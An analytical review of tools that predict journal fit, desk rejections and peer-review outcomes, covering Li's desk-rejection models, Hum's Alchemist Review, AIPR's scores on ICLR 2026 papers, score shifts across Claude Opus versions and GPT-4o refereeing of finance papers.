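Predicting whether a paper will be published at all is a different task from predicting where, so a journal finder's accuracy is no evidence that it could screen submissions. The task also seems to be hard. In *Can machine learning algorithms predict publication outcomes?*, Koneru, Wei and colleagues tried it with 5,302 preprints about COVID-19, about half of which appeared in a peer-reviewed venue within a year. Their models used features such as the number of references, the readability of the abstract and early downloads. The best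 model had a macro F1 score of 0.674, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A model that used the full text might do better.

### Publishers' own finders

Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and other large publishers offer free finders that cover only their own journals. Nagoya University's library guide *Evaluation of Target Journals* therefore advises authors to use several finders. These tools often show how quickly a journal responds and what share of manuscripts it accepts, according to the University of Borås's guide *Journal finders*.

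Publishers have a commercial reason to keep a paper among their own titles. Molecular Connections' *Journal Recommendation System*, a product page aimed partly at publishers, advertises better "portfolio performance" as well as fewer misdirected manuscripts. A tool limited to one publisher's journals can still give good advice if one of them suits the paper. But an author who uses only that tool won't learn about a better match elsewhere. De Campos and colleagues also point out that little information is available about how such finders work.

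Feng and colleagues compared two of these tools with Pubmender. Elsevier's top ten included the right journal for 21% of papers and Springer's for 18%, while Pubmender's included it for 90% and 91% of the same papers. The test favoured Pubmender, though. It used only five Elsevier journals and seven Springer ones, chosen because they had many papers in the data, and Pubmender does best on large journals. Pubmender's 1,130 journals also included only 45 of the roughly 2,300 that Elsevier publishes, so Elsevier's finder had many more Elsevier titles to choose from.

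Independent finders also have gaps. JANE, a free tool that searches across publishers, relies on the PubMed database. *Educator's Blueprint*, a guide for authors in medical education, warns that JANE may underrepresent newer journals and those that PubMed doesn't index.

### Do finders narrow what journals receive?

If many authors followed a finder's advice, each journal would probably receive more papers like those it had already published and fewer surprising ones. Developers would retrain the finder on the resulting articles, which would strengthen the pattern. Small and new journals could lose submissions because the finder has few of their papers to learn from.

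A journal finder that ignores authors' names might lead them to publish more widely, even as each journal's contents became more uniform. Authors already publish in a narrow range of journals, as the success of predictions from their names alone shows. Such a finder could point them to journals they had never heard of, which was one of Feng and colleagues' aims.

Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The accuracy tests compare suggestions with the journals where past papers appeared and don't follow what authors do with the advice. Macri and colleagues say that even the tools' basic promise of faster and more successful publication still needs testing. A good study would give a journal finder to a random half of a group of authors and track where everyone in the group submitted papers, including those that journals rejected.

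## Desk rejection: what a model learns from editors' decisions, and the tools now in use

A model can learn to predict desk rejections from past manuscripts and the editors' decisions on them. In *Desk rejection of submissions to academic journals*, Menghan Li trained several models to predict these decisions at one leading journal. The journal desk-rejected 62% of its submissions, so rejecting every submission would match the editors' decisions 62% of the time. All of Li's models beat that baseline, and the best reached 72% accuracy.

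The models used the abstract and information about the authors to predict editors' decisions. Much of their predictive power came from the paper's topic. Style also helped, since editors favoured long abstracts with concrete, descriptive words and keywords from fashionable subjects. The authors' submission histories and co-authorships were predictive too. Considering topic is legitimate, because an editor should reject a paper on the wrong topic, but using authors' records carries the same risk of favouritism as it does in journal finders.

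### Why ten points is a modest gain

The journal's editors rejected 62 of every 100 submissions and sent 38 to review. Predicting rejection for every paper would therefore be wrong 38 times. A model with 72% accuracy is wrong 28 times, only about a quarter fewer.

Accuracy also hides which errors remain. The three imaginary filters below all match the editors on 72 papers out of 100.

| | Strict filter | Balanced filter | Lenient filter |
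|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away, of the 62 papers editors rejected | 62 | 48 | 34 |
| Turned away, of the 38 papers editors sent to review | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Decisions that match the editors' | 72 | 72 | 72 |

The lenient filter would spare editors a third of their reading without rejecting any paper they thought worth reviewing, while the strict filter would reject almost three quarters of those papers. A journal choosing a filter needs to know separately how often it rejects papers that editors would send to review and how often it passes papers that they would reject.

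Ten points is still a bigger gain over rejecting everything than the second NeurIPS committee achieved in 2021. But that committee had a harder task, because it judged papers after full review, while Li's models could gain a lot from recognizing topics the journal didn't want.

### Whether the editors chose well

Li also tested the editors' decisions by using the bibliographic database Microsoft Academic to track what happened to rejected papers. Desk-rejected papers were less likely to be published in another journal than papers rejected after review. Part of the difference may come from the reviews, since authors who receive comments can improve a paper before sending it elsewhere.

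Her second test uses citations. An editor who opens a manuscript can notice things that its topic, wording and author list don't reveal. Li estimated whether this extra knowledge was worth anything, in three steps:

1. A statistical model predicts each paper's chance of surviving the desk from its topic, style and authors. It also uses an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the editor's decision but should have no other connection with citations.
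2. The gap between this prediction and the actual decision stands in for whatever else the editor saw. A paper with a 20% chance that the editor nevertheless sent to review has a large positive gap.
3. A second model relates citations to the paper's characteristics, the decision and the gap.

Among papers with the same predicted chance of being sent to review, those that the editors did send went on to receive significantly more citations. If this difference reflects the editors' judgement, they know something useful that is missing from the model's inputs, and a journal that replaced them with such a model would lose that knowledge.

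Citations are a weak test of editors' judgement, though. Papers that passed the desk received reviews, and some appeared in a leading journal, both of which could raise citations regardless of merit. Li's method is meant to separate these effects from the editors' knowledge, but it works only if the instrument has no other link to citations. Editors also favoured trending subjects, which probably attract more citations anyway, so editors and citing authors may just share a taste for the same subjects.

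An average difference is also weak evidence about rare, important papers. Li recalls that three leading economics journals rejected George Akerlof's paper on the market for "lemons", two of them as trivial. Akerlof later won a Nobel Prize. Li concludes that desk rejection is efficient, or at least not random. Her evidence is good support for the claim that it isn't random, but much weaker support for the claim that it is efficient.

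### Predicting reviews from surface features

An older experiment worked surprisingly well with even less information. *AI-assisted peer review* (Checco, Bracciale and colleagues, 2021) collected about 3,300 manuscripts from a 2018 wireless communications conference (WCNC) and from ICLR's 2018 and 2019 meetings. It trained a small neural network on each paper's words, length, file size and readability scores. The network had no information about word order, so it could not follow an argument.

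For WCNC, the network predicted acceptance or rejection correctly for 74% of new papers. Checco and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, though rejecting every paper would have scored about 52%. For ICLR, they found no useful link between a paper's content and the final decision, so they predicted the reviewers' average score instead. The network's average error was 0.79 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.96 for always guessing the median. Reviewers rarely used the ends of the scale, which made the median hard to beat.

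Some of the network's rules came from coincidences in the data. It marked down one ICLR paper for not containing the word "decoding", probably because the conference had received many papers on the topic. An early version treated certain first names as a good sign.

Checco and colleagues offer two explanations for the network's success. Careless presentation may go with careless research, in which case a filter based on surface features would be crude but reasonable. Or bad formatting and awkward English may put reviewers off good research, and then the filter would automate their prejudice. Past decisions fit both explanations, but an experiment could distinguish them by giving some reviewers a polished version of a paper and others an unpolished one.

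If the second explanation is right, the software is more useful to authors than to editors. It could warn authors about superficial problems before they submit, which would especially help those writing in a second language. LLMs have since weakened the first explanation, because careless authors can now produce polished prose too.

Checco and colleagues mainly warn that machine-learning methods are "inherently conservative" because they train on the past. If papers from some country were once weak, or reviewers once treated them unfairly, a model trained on those reviews would keep giving the country's papers lower scores after its research had improved. They have the same worry about innovative topics. They add that a warning from the software could change what human reviewers care about, for instance by making typos seem more important.

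They expected AI to help most with formatting, plagiarism and scope, and least with soundness, novelty and impact. That forecast quickly became outdated, since vendors now sell scores for novelty, rigor and significance.

### Selective labels

Retraining on newer papers ought to correct an outdated model. A desk filter may never get the evidence it needs, because of the problem of selective labels:

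1. Editors have tended to desk-reject papers that use an unfamiliar method. A filter trained on their decisions gives such papers low scores.
2. The journal turns these papers away. No reviewer reads them, so nobody finds out which ones were good.
3. A year later, the developers retrain the filter. If they treat its rejections as correct answers, it will seem to have made no mistakes on those papers. If they leave the rejected papers out, the new data will contain hardly any papers that use the method.
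4. The low scores persist either way, and the filter's measured accuracy gives no hint of a problem.

When a weak paper gets past the filter, it receives bad reviews, and retraining on these makes the filter more likely to reject similar papers. The journal has no matching evidence from wrongly rejected papers that would make the filter less likely to reject good ones.

Tracing rejected papers to other journals, as Li did, recovers some of the missing outcomes. But it takes years and misses good papers whose authors gave up. It would also work badly if the other journals used the same filter, because they would reject the same papers.

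### Sending a random share to review

A journal can find the filter's mistakes directly by sending some of the flagged papers to review anyway. It has to choose them at random, and the reviewers shouldn't know which papers the filter flagged.

Suppose the filter flags 1,000 papers in a year, and the journal reviews 100 of them and rejects the rest. If six of the 100 are accepted, the best estimate is that 6% of the flagged papers deserved acceptance, which would mean about 54 false rejections among the 900 unreviewed papers. With three reviews per paper, the check requires 300 reviews, and the filter still saves 2,700.

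The estimate is rough, because six acceptances in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%. Even if reviewers accepted none of the 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 27 false rejections. A journal would need a larger sample, or several years of data, to find out whether the filter was unfair to a particular subfield.

The journal can sample some papers more heavily than others, as long as every flagged paper has a known chance of review. It might review one in five papers just below the cut-off and one in twenty of those with the lowest scores. Each accepted paper from the first group would count as five in the estimate, and each from the second as twenty. Letting editors choose flagged papers that look interesting can't replace this sampling, because they will miss the kinds of papers they undervalue.

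Reviewers would accept some of the papers that even a good filter rejects, because reviewing is as noisy as the NeurIPS experiments found. The filter's mistakes are therefore more usefully compared with those that editors make at the desk. A journal could measure editors' mistakes in the same way, by sending a random share of their desk rejections to review.

Another option is to score every paper, ignore the scores until reviewing is over, and then compare them with the decisions. This gives an outcome for every paper but saves no work during the trial. The validation of AIPR, an LLM quality score, used a similar method on ICLR 2026 papers.

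### Journal-fit scores in ScholarOne

Many journals receive manuscripts through ScholarOne, a system owned by Silverchair. Silverchair now offers publishers an AI tool within ScholarOne, Alchemist Review, made by the company Hum. The tool scores each new submission for novelty, rigor, significance and fit with the journal's scope. It also flags retracted papers, fabricated references and suspicious citation patterns. Editors make the decision. Silverchair promises that desk rejections will take minutes, but its announcement gives no error rates.

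Hum has published one figure of its own, from a test comparing the tool's scores for 558 manuscripts with editors' first decisions. Editors rejected or redirected 98.7% of the papers that scored below 5 out of 10, and Hum concludes that the tool is "almost never wrong" when it flags a paper as a poor fit.

Hum doesn't report what share of all 558 manuscripts the editors rejected, and the 98.7% figure means little without that base rate. If they rejected 90%, papers picked at random would have matched their decisions about 90% of the time, but if they rejected half, 98.7% would be impressive. Hum doesn't say how many papers scored below 5 either. At least 75 must have, because no smaller group can produce 98.7%, but a filter that flags 75 papers saves much less work than one that flags 300. It is also unclear whether the editors saw the scores before deciding. If they did, the scores may have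 influenced their decisions and produced some of the agreement.

Hum defends editors' decisions as the benchmark for its tool on the grounds that editors judge whether a paper suits their particular journal. This defense is reasonable for scope but poor for rigor, which an editor with a few minutes can easily misjudge. Even scope involves more than resemblance to a journal's usual papers. Reiter, for example, considers whether an off-topic paper has an obvious alternative venue, and tries to be tolerant of interdisciplinary papers that have none.

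### A local pre-screen for health sciences

A journal that sends unpublished manuscripts to an outside AI company loses some control over them. Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes running open-weight LLMs on the journal's own computers to avoid this. The system would first remove authors' names and any hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI reviewer. Three LLMs would then score the manuscript from 1 to 5 on methods, statistics, clarity and citations.

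A paper would normally go to human reviewers if its average score was at least 3.5 and no criterion averaged below 2. Otherwise it would go back to its authors with the models' comments. The reviewers wouldn't see the scores, so they couldn't be swayed by them. By default, the models could ask for revisions but couldn't reject a paper permanently.

Authors could also opt in to rejection by AI alone, so that no person would see the failed submission. Boos suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that this might make rejection less painful. The rule is strict because it applies whenever two of the three models score a paper below 3.5 on the same criterion, even though 3 is supposed to mean "borderline". A paper that got 3 for clarity from two models and 5 on its other ten scores would average 4.67 and still be rejected.

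Nobody has tried this system on real manuscripts, so its error rates are unknown, and Boos describes the cut-offs as provisional. The closest evidence Boos cites is discouraging. Shen and colleagues asked five open LLMs to predict the journal-ranking quartile of each of 200 transplantation manuscripts. The best configuration was right 35% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, but models small enough to run locally generally lag behind the best commercial ones.

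Boos recognizes that AI-only rejection could turn away good work unnoticed, for instance from a minority subfield, and proposes logging every such rejection for later audits. Auditors could use the logs to find out whether the models reject one subfield more often than others, but not to judge whether its papers deserved rejection, because no reviewer would have read them. Sending a random share of papers to reviewers would help, but authors who wanted privacy would have to agree to it in advance.

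### Flagging rule-breakers at ICLR 2026

ICLR screened its 2026 submissions for rule violations and left judgments of merit to reviewers. It required authors to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for the content of their papers; breaking these rules could lead to desk rejection. ICLR then used AI-text detectors to find papers that might contain a lot of LLM-generated text, and passed these to area chairs. Because detectors sometimes flag human writing, the conference would not act on a detector's result alone. Reiter takes the same view at TACL, where editors check every suspected case by hand.

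The chairs disclosed less about the checks than about the rules. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear what detector score would trigger a check or what other evidence the chairs would look for. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't estimate how many honest authors came under suspicion.

Fabricated references, which ICLR checked separately, are easier to verify. The detection company GPTZero did its own scan of 300 ICLR submissions, and Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that it found more than 50 fabrications, each of which three to five reviewers had missed. This suggests that reviewers often don't check references. But it is a vendor's count of its product's successes, and doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms or misses fabrications.

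### CHI 2027: a merit report withdrawn

CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, received 6,730 complete submissions for 2026. The CHI 2026 rules, published in August 2025, added a category called Assisted Desk Reject for papers with grossly inadequate literature reviews, methods or data, and for papers whose contribution was too small for their length. Despite the name, people made these decisions. CHI 2026 later published statistics on the rejections by subcommittee and reason, but these don't show how many were mistakes.

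For 2027, the organizers planned to add AI to this step. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes a tool that assesses papers for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If its report suggested rejection, the associate chair managing the paper would read the paper and the report before deciding. Two more senior committee members would have to confirm a rejection.

The plan drew criticism on the social network Mastodon. On August 27, Will Crichton (2026) linked to CHI's description of the process and wrote that the aim was to desk-reject 40–50% of submissions after chairs read AI-generated summaries. Florian Echtler (2026) asked CHI to publish the prompt or rubric and to name the model. Two days later, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) listed the tool as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", although the process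 page still describes it.

CHI 2027 kept a simpler tool that flags possible desk rejections. Reasons for desk rejection include using the wrong template, leaving author names visible, being out of scope, ignoring the field's literature and being "very sloppy". Chairs check the flagged papers and decide whether to reject them. Cox and colleagues discuss how they tested each tool and plan a further report after the conference. In their tests of the desk-reject tool, people and software made different kinds of mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

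Cox and colleagues also concede that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to protect authors. The person needs the time and confidence to disagree with the software. *Insights Into the Program Committee* (Grootjen and Matviienko, 2026) reports that CHI 2027 has 642 associate chairs, down from 1,109 a year earlier, mainly because each paper in full review now has only one. Each handles about 15 papers, and a busy chair may find it easier to confirm a flag than to dispute it.

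CHI could test for this by hiding the flag on a random half of the flagged papers and asking chairs to screen them all as usual. If chairs rejected many more of the papers with visible flags, either the tool was identifying real problems they would have missed, or they were trusting it too much. Sending some of the disputed papers to full review would help show which.

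## AIPR at ICLR 2026: a language model's score as a first filter

AIPR is a commercial service that uses an LLM to review a manuscript and give it a quality score out of 100. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) scored 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared the scores with the conference's decisions to test whether low scores identify weak submissions. ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so the test avoided the selective labels problem.

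Georgantas founded AIPR and would profit from a good result. As a safeguard, the test was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and success criteria were public before anyone compared scores with decisions. The data and analysis code are also public, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they can't rebuild the scorer because the prompts are secret.

### How AIPR scores a paper

AIPR processes a paper in three steps:

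1. An LLM reads the PDF, following about 2,200 words of instructions. It scores the paper out of 100 for novelty, rigor, applicability, clarity and citations, and quotes the passages that its comments refer to.
2. The LLM reads the paper again, this time as an editor. It checks the earlier comments against the text and searches OpenAlex, a bibliographic database, for missing citations.
3. A fixed formula combines the five scores.

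overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigor + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

A paper with 60 for novelty, 70 for rigor, 65 for applicability, 75 for clarity and 100 for citations would get 66.5 overall. In this test every paper got 100 for citations, because the search returned nothing and the software gave full marks when the list of missing references was empty. The fault raised most scores slightly (the example paper would get 65 without citations) but hardly affected the ranking.

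The choice of weights made little difference either, since equal weights gave the same accuracy. Novelty has more than a third of the total weight, yet it predicted decisions worst of the four working scores (AUROC 0.72), while rigor predicted them best (0.78).

### The sample and the risk of memorization

The sample contained 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 accepted as orals, the talks that ICLR gives to a few top papers. Accepted papers made up half the sample, a much higher share than at the conference itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored all 300 papers. GPT-5.4, the larger model that AIPR's customers get, scored 100 of them.

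An LLM trained on the decisions could repeat them. GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff is August 2025, and ICLR released its decisions in January 2026, so this model couldn't have memorized them. It also had no access to the reviews while scoring. Its training data might have included some of the papers, because 70 had appeared as preprints before the cutoff, but leaving those out barely changed the result.

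### How well the scores matched the decisions

The smaller model's scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUROC of 0.82, and the larger model reached 0.87 on its 100 papers. The rank correlation with reviewers' average ratings was 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.60 for the larger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The table gives the smaller model's results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

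| AIPR score | 44–63 | 64–66 | 67–69 | 70–71 | 72–81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 59 | 52 | 56 | 49 | 84 |
| Rejected | 53 | 40 | 25 | 17 | 15 |
| Accepted as posters | 4 | 10 | 22 | 23 | 41 |
| Accepted as orals | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 28 |

ICLR rejected 90% of the papers that scored 63 or less. It rejected all 15 papers in the larger model's lowest band, but with so few papers the true rate could be as low as 80%.

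Orals are a third of the accepted papers in the sample but only about 4% of those at the conference, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*. They are easier to tell from rejected papers than posters are, so the extra orals make the test a little too easy. Judging by the counts in the table, correcting for this would lower the AUROC by only about 0.01.

AIPR was much worse at ranking good papers. Among accepted papers, the correlation between its scores and the reviewers' ratings was only 0.11. Human committees have the same weakness. Georgantas recommends using the score only to find weak papers.

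Some of AIPR's criticisms closely matched the reviewers'. One rejected paper, which scored 58, built a three-year timeline out of disconnected video clips, and both AIPR and a human reviewer questioned how it did this. But the larger model gave 77 to another rejected paper that was well written and well executed. Its reviewers found little new in it and thought it was arguably a trivial combination of existing methods. AIPR also can't run an experiment or rederive a proof, so it will miss flaws that only such checks reveal.

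### What the pipeline adds to a simple prompt

Georgantas also used a one-paragraph prompt to have GPT-5.4 score the same 100 papers from 0 to 100, with a brief reason for each score. These scores had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.87 for the full pipeline, which processed nearly eight times as much text per paper. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09) and did not meet the pre-registered standard, although a sample of 100 papers is only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.10 or more. Most of AIPR's accuracy therefore seems to come from a model that any editor could use directly.

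The pipeline's clearer gain was in making scores more consistent. When GPT-5.4 scored the same paper again, the standard deviation was typically 0.7 points with the pipeline and 2.8 with the simple prompt. The test covered only ten papers with two repeat runs each, but the pipeline's scores varied less on nearly all of them.

However, it is easier for scores to be steady when they fall in a narrow range. A program that gave every paper 70 would be perfectly steady but useless for screening. The larger model's scores cluster around 70, so almost every paper scored above the cut-off of 60 that Georgantas had registered in advance. As a result, the cut-off separated accepted from rejected papers hardly better than chance. The same cut-off worked reasonably well with the simple prompt.

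Other LLM reviewers vary more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review ten ICLR 2026 papers ten times each. A paper's rating typically varied by about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and by 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Review Arcade* (2026), four open-weight models scored papers three times each, and for 40.5% of papers at least one score differed from the others. Their average accuracy hardly changed between runs, so a venue that checked only the average would miss the score changes that matter to individual authors. Changing the prompt affected average accuracy much more than repeating the run did.

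Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation but not the errors a model makes every time. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of LLMs agreed with each other more than human committees do, but that agreement between models from different families was lower and sometimes worse than random. Agreement within one family may therefore partly reflect shared tendencies.

### The cost of a rejection threshold

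Georgantas wants low scores to prompt a closer look by a person, who makes the decision. An overloaded venue might be tempted to skip that step. At ICLR, automatically rejecting every paper that scored 63 or less would have removed 53 of the 150 rejected papers in the sample (35%) and 6 of the 150 accepted ones (4%).

ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions, so out of 1,000 papers:

- Full review would turn down 726. The filter catches 35% of these, or about 257.
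- Full review would accept 274. The filter loses 4% of these, or about 11.
- The filter turns away 268 papers in all, and 11 of these are false rejections.

Across all 19,525 submissions to the 2026 conference, the filter would have turned away about 5,200 papers, including about 214 of the 5,355 that ICLR accepted. The estimate of 214 is based on six papers in the sample, so any number from about 100 to 450 is plausible.

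The filter would have spared reviewers roughly 20,000 of the 76,139 reviews, since ICLR's papers received about 3.9 each. At three hours per review, the working figure in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, that is 60,000 hours, or about 280 hours for each accepted paper the filter would have screened out.

The estimate of correct rejections is rougher. The 27.4% acceptance rate counts withdrawn and desk-rejected papers among the submissions, but the sample included neither. Among papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 39%. Withdrawn papers had lower average ratings than rejected ones (3.36 against 3.96, according to Paper Copilot), so the filter would probably have rejected more of them than the calculation assumes. The estimate of 214 false rejections doesn't depend on this.

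A stricter filter quickly becomes expensive. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions as the cut-off rises.

| Reject papers scoring | 63 or less | 66 or less | 69 or less | 71 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers turned away | 268 | 483 | 661 | 801 |
| False rejections | 11 | 33 | 90 | 148 |
| Share of acceptable papers lost | 4% | 12% | 33% | 54% |
| Acceptable share of the papers this step adds | 4% | 10% | 32% | 42% |

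Raising the cut-off from 63 to 66 triples the false rejections, but ICLR would reject nine in ten of the extra papers anyway. Raising it again to 69 would remove papers scoring 67 to 69, which have a 32% chance of acceptance. That is higher than the average submission's chance, so a score in that range is no reason to reject a paper. For cut-offs above 63, the true number of false rejections is slightly higher than the table shows because the sample has too many orals, which rarely score low. With ICLR's actual mix of posters and orals, a cut-off of 66 would cause about 38 false rejections instead of 33.

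Small errors also matter in this range. Between 16 and 19 of the 300 papers received each score from 64 to 66, so moving the cut-off by one point changes the outcome for about 6% of the sample.

### Comparison with human decisions

The 214 false rejections are about 1% of all submissions, far less than the noise that the NeurIPS experiments found in human decisions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* simulates a rerun of ICLR 2026 in which only 52.4% of the accepted papers are accepted again and about 2,500 are replaced by others. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. The real figure may be higher, since the same method underestimated the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021.

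The filter can still do harm. Papers that pass it go on to a noisy committee, so its errors add to the human ones.

Many of the 214 are probably borderline papers that another committee would have rejected, but that committee would also have accepted some of the flagged papers that the first one turned down. Since neither committee is special, the second would be expected to accept about as many flagged papers as the first did, though not all the same ones. Inconsistency in human review makes it uncertain which papers the filter wrongly rejects, but it is no reason to expect fewer of them.

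AIPR's consistency also has a drawback for authors, because a paper it scored wrongly at one conference would get nearly the same score at the next.

AIPR may also match committees' decisions partly because it shares reviewers' habits. Its scores for rigor and clarity were strongly correlated (0.73), which suggests that the LLM judged rigor partly by how well a paper was written. If reviewers do the same, the two will agree whether or not the research is sound. Some reviewers probably also used LLMs, so part of the agreement may be between one AI and another. However, using an LLM doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of decisions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the AI reviews ICLR 2026 received predicted decisions less well than the human reviews did (AUROC of 0.71 against 0.82). Better evidence of quality would come from outcomes that don't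 depend on reviewers' taste, such as whether the results replicate or whether a paper contains a known error.

### When the model changes

A cut-off that works for one model may not work for another. In AIPR, the lowest-scoring fifth of papers had scores up to 63 with GPT-5.4-mini and up to 70 with GPT-5.4. Only 59% of the papers in the smaller model's lowest fifth were also in the larger model's.

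New versions of the same model can differ even more. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, using the conference's own form. The form has a rating from 1 to 4, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Anthropic's Claude Opus became much harsher within eight months:

| Claude Opus version | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.5 |
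|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | February | April | May | July | September |
| Papers rated 3 or 4 | 82% | 46% | 54% | 17% | 12% |

Human reviewers gave the same papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. A filter that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5.

A pre-registered test on 183 randomly chosen submissions confirmed the shift. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of them and Opus 5.5 only 10%, and no paper moved from reject to accept. Google's Gemini models showed a similar drop. Repeating a review with the same version changed the recommendation for at most five of the 24 papers, so chance can't explain the shift. Even when told to favour about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

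To find the cause, Guo took reviews that both Opus versions had written of the same 79 papers, removed the ratings, and had each version rate both sets of criticisms without seeing the papers. Criticisms by Opus 5.5 led to a favourable rating 35 percentage points less often than those by Opus 4.6. Given the same criticisms, Opus 5.5 was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.6, but it was harsher when it could also see the paper.

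Opus 5.5 also found more to criticize, with a median of 27 weaknesses per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another LLM checked a sample of these against the papers and found support for 83%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6. So the newer version may be better at finding faults but a worse filter at the old cut-off. Most papers have some faults, and a venue has to decide how many it will tolerate. Guo suggests using LLMs to find possible problems and rank papers, and letting people weigh the problems.

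The two versions agreed more closely on rankings than on ratings. When Guo asked them to place 57 papers on a percentile scale, their answers correlated at 0.73. If each version picked its top 30%, they agreed on 83% of the papers, while their ordinary ratings agreed on only 57%, no better than chance. A conference could therefore flag the lowest-ranked quarter of submissions instead of everything below a fixed score. A journal, which receives papers one at a time, could compare each one with last year's submissions, scored by the same version. Such a filter always flags the same share of papers, however good they are. In Guo's test, ranking also didn't clearly improve agreement with human reviewers.

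Newer models aren't always harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three open-weight models and their successors on research proposals derived from conference submissions. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so an editor reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test runs on papers of known quality before switching versions. If scores have only shifted overall, a new cut-off is enough. If the ranking has changed, the venue has to score its papers again, and if nearly all scores are the same, it shouldn't use the new version.

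Choosing papers for such a test is getting harder because newer models remember some past submissions. Given only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had decided on in 2026, Opus 5.5 recognized 28. It named a first author 27 times and was right each time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recognized none. Remembering a paper may also bias a model's judgment of it. Opus 4.6 favoured all 11 decided papers that it said it recognized, when about five would have been expected. It is safer to score papers before their outcomes are known. Guo has registered a test that does this on up to 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, whose decisions are due on December 16, 2026.

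## Finance and economics papers: what a language model's verdict measures

ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can check an LLM's score against the opinions of people who reviewed the same paper. Finance and accounting journals keep their reviews confidential. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (October 2026), Hai Lu, Yichen Luo and Luping Yu therefore used the one result that outsiders can see, whether a paper later appeared in a leading journal. They conclude that an LLM can judge a finance paper's correctness and clarity, but not its importance. Their data support the claim about correctness and clarity better than the claim about importance. If both claims hold, journals could leave technical checks to software and judgments of importance to people.

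### GPT-4o as a referee

The papers came from the 2024 annual meeting of the American Finance Association (AFA) and six 2024 finance meetings of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Lu, Luo and Yu used the version that each conference had posted, so later revisions couldn't affect the scores. They excluded a poster session for PhD students and four papers with incomplete author data or a risk of leaked outcomes, leaving 276 papers. Within two years of the meeting, 18 of these (6.5%) had appeared in one of the top three finance journals.

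The referee was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A short prompt asked it for a report, a recommendation, an overall score out of 100, and scores out of 10 on four dimensions:

- Originality: whether the paper has a new idea, angle, dataset or design.
- Significance: how important the question is, and how large the contribution would be if the results are correct.
- Correctness: whether the analysis, design and interpretation are convincing.
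- Exposition: how clear and well organized the paper is.

GPT-4o refereed each paper four times in separate sessions, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then estimated how each score related to the chance of publication, holding constant the paper's length, its number of authors and the conference.

The PDFs included the authors' names, so the researchers also controlled for the authors' standing. They recorded whether any author worked at a top-20 finance school, how many articles the most published author already had in the three journals, and whether any author had recently been an editor at one of them. None of these measures predicted publication in this sample, probably because the conferences had already selected strong authors. On 82% of the papers, at least one author had previously published in one of the three journals.

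GPT-4o's memory of its training data could also bias the results. That data ended on October 1, 2023, before any of the papers came out, but an author's website might already have mentioned that a journal had asked for revisions. The researchers gave GPT-4o each paper's title and authors and asked whether the paper had been published. For 90% of papers, it answered that it didn't know. It called 10.4% of the unpublished papers published, compared with 7.4% of the published ones. Accounting for these answers barely changed the results, so memory is unlikely to explain them.

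### Which scores predicted publication

A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to appear in a top-three journal. That is a rise of 2.9 percentage points from the base rate of 6.5%, so most high-scoring papers still didn't appear in one. The estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with a relative increase of anywhere from about 4% to 85%.

The table gives odds ratios, which show how the odds of publication change when a score rises by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

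| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with referee guide | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.64 (1.09–2.46) | 1.23 | 2.24 (0.97–5.19) |
| Originality | 0.93 (0.62–1.41) | 0.83 | 0.86 (0.56–1.34) |
| Significance | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) | 0.80 | 1.48 (0.83–2.62) |
| Correctness | 2.00 (1.01–3.93) | 2.13 | 1.97 (1.11–3.50) |
| Exposition | 1.95 (1.20–3.17) | 1.01 | 1.63 (0.93–2.86) |

GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The correctness score alone predicted publication better than the overall score, which combines all four.

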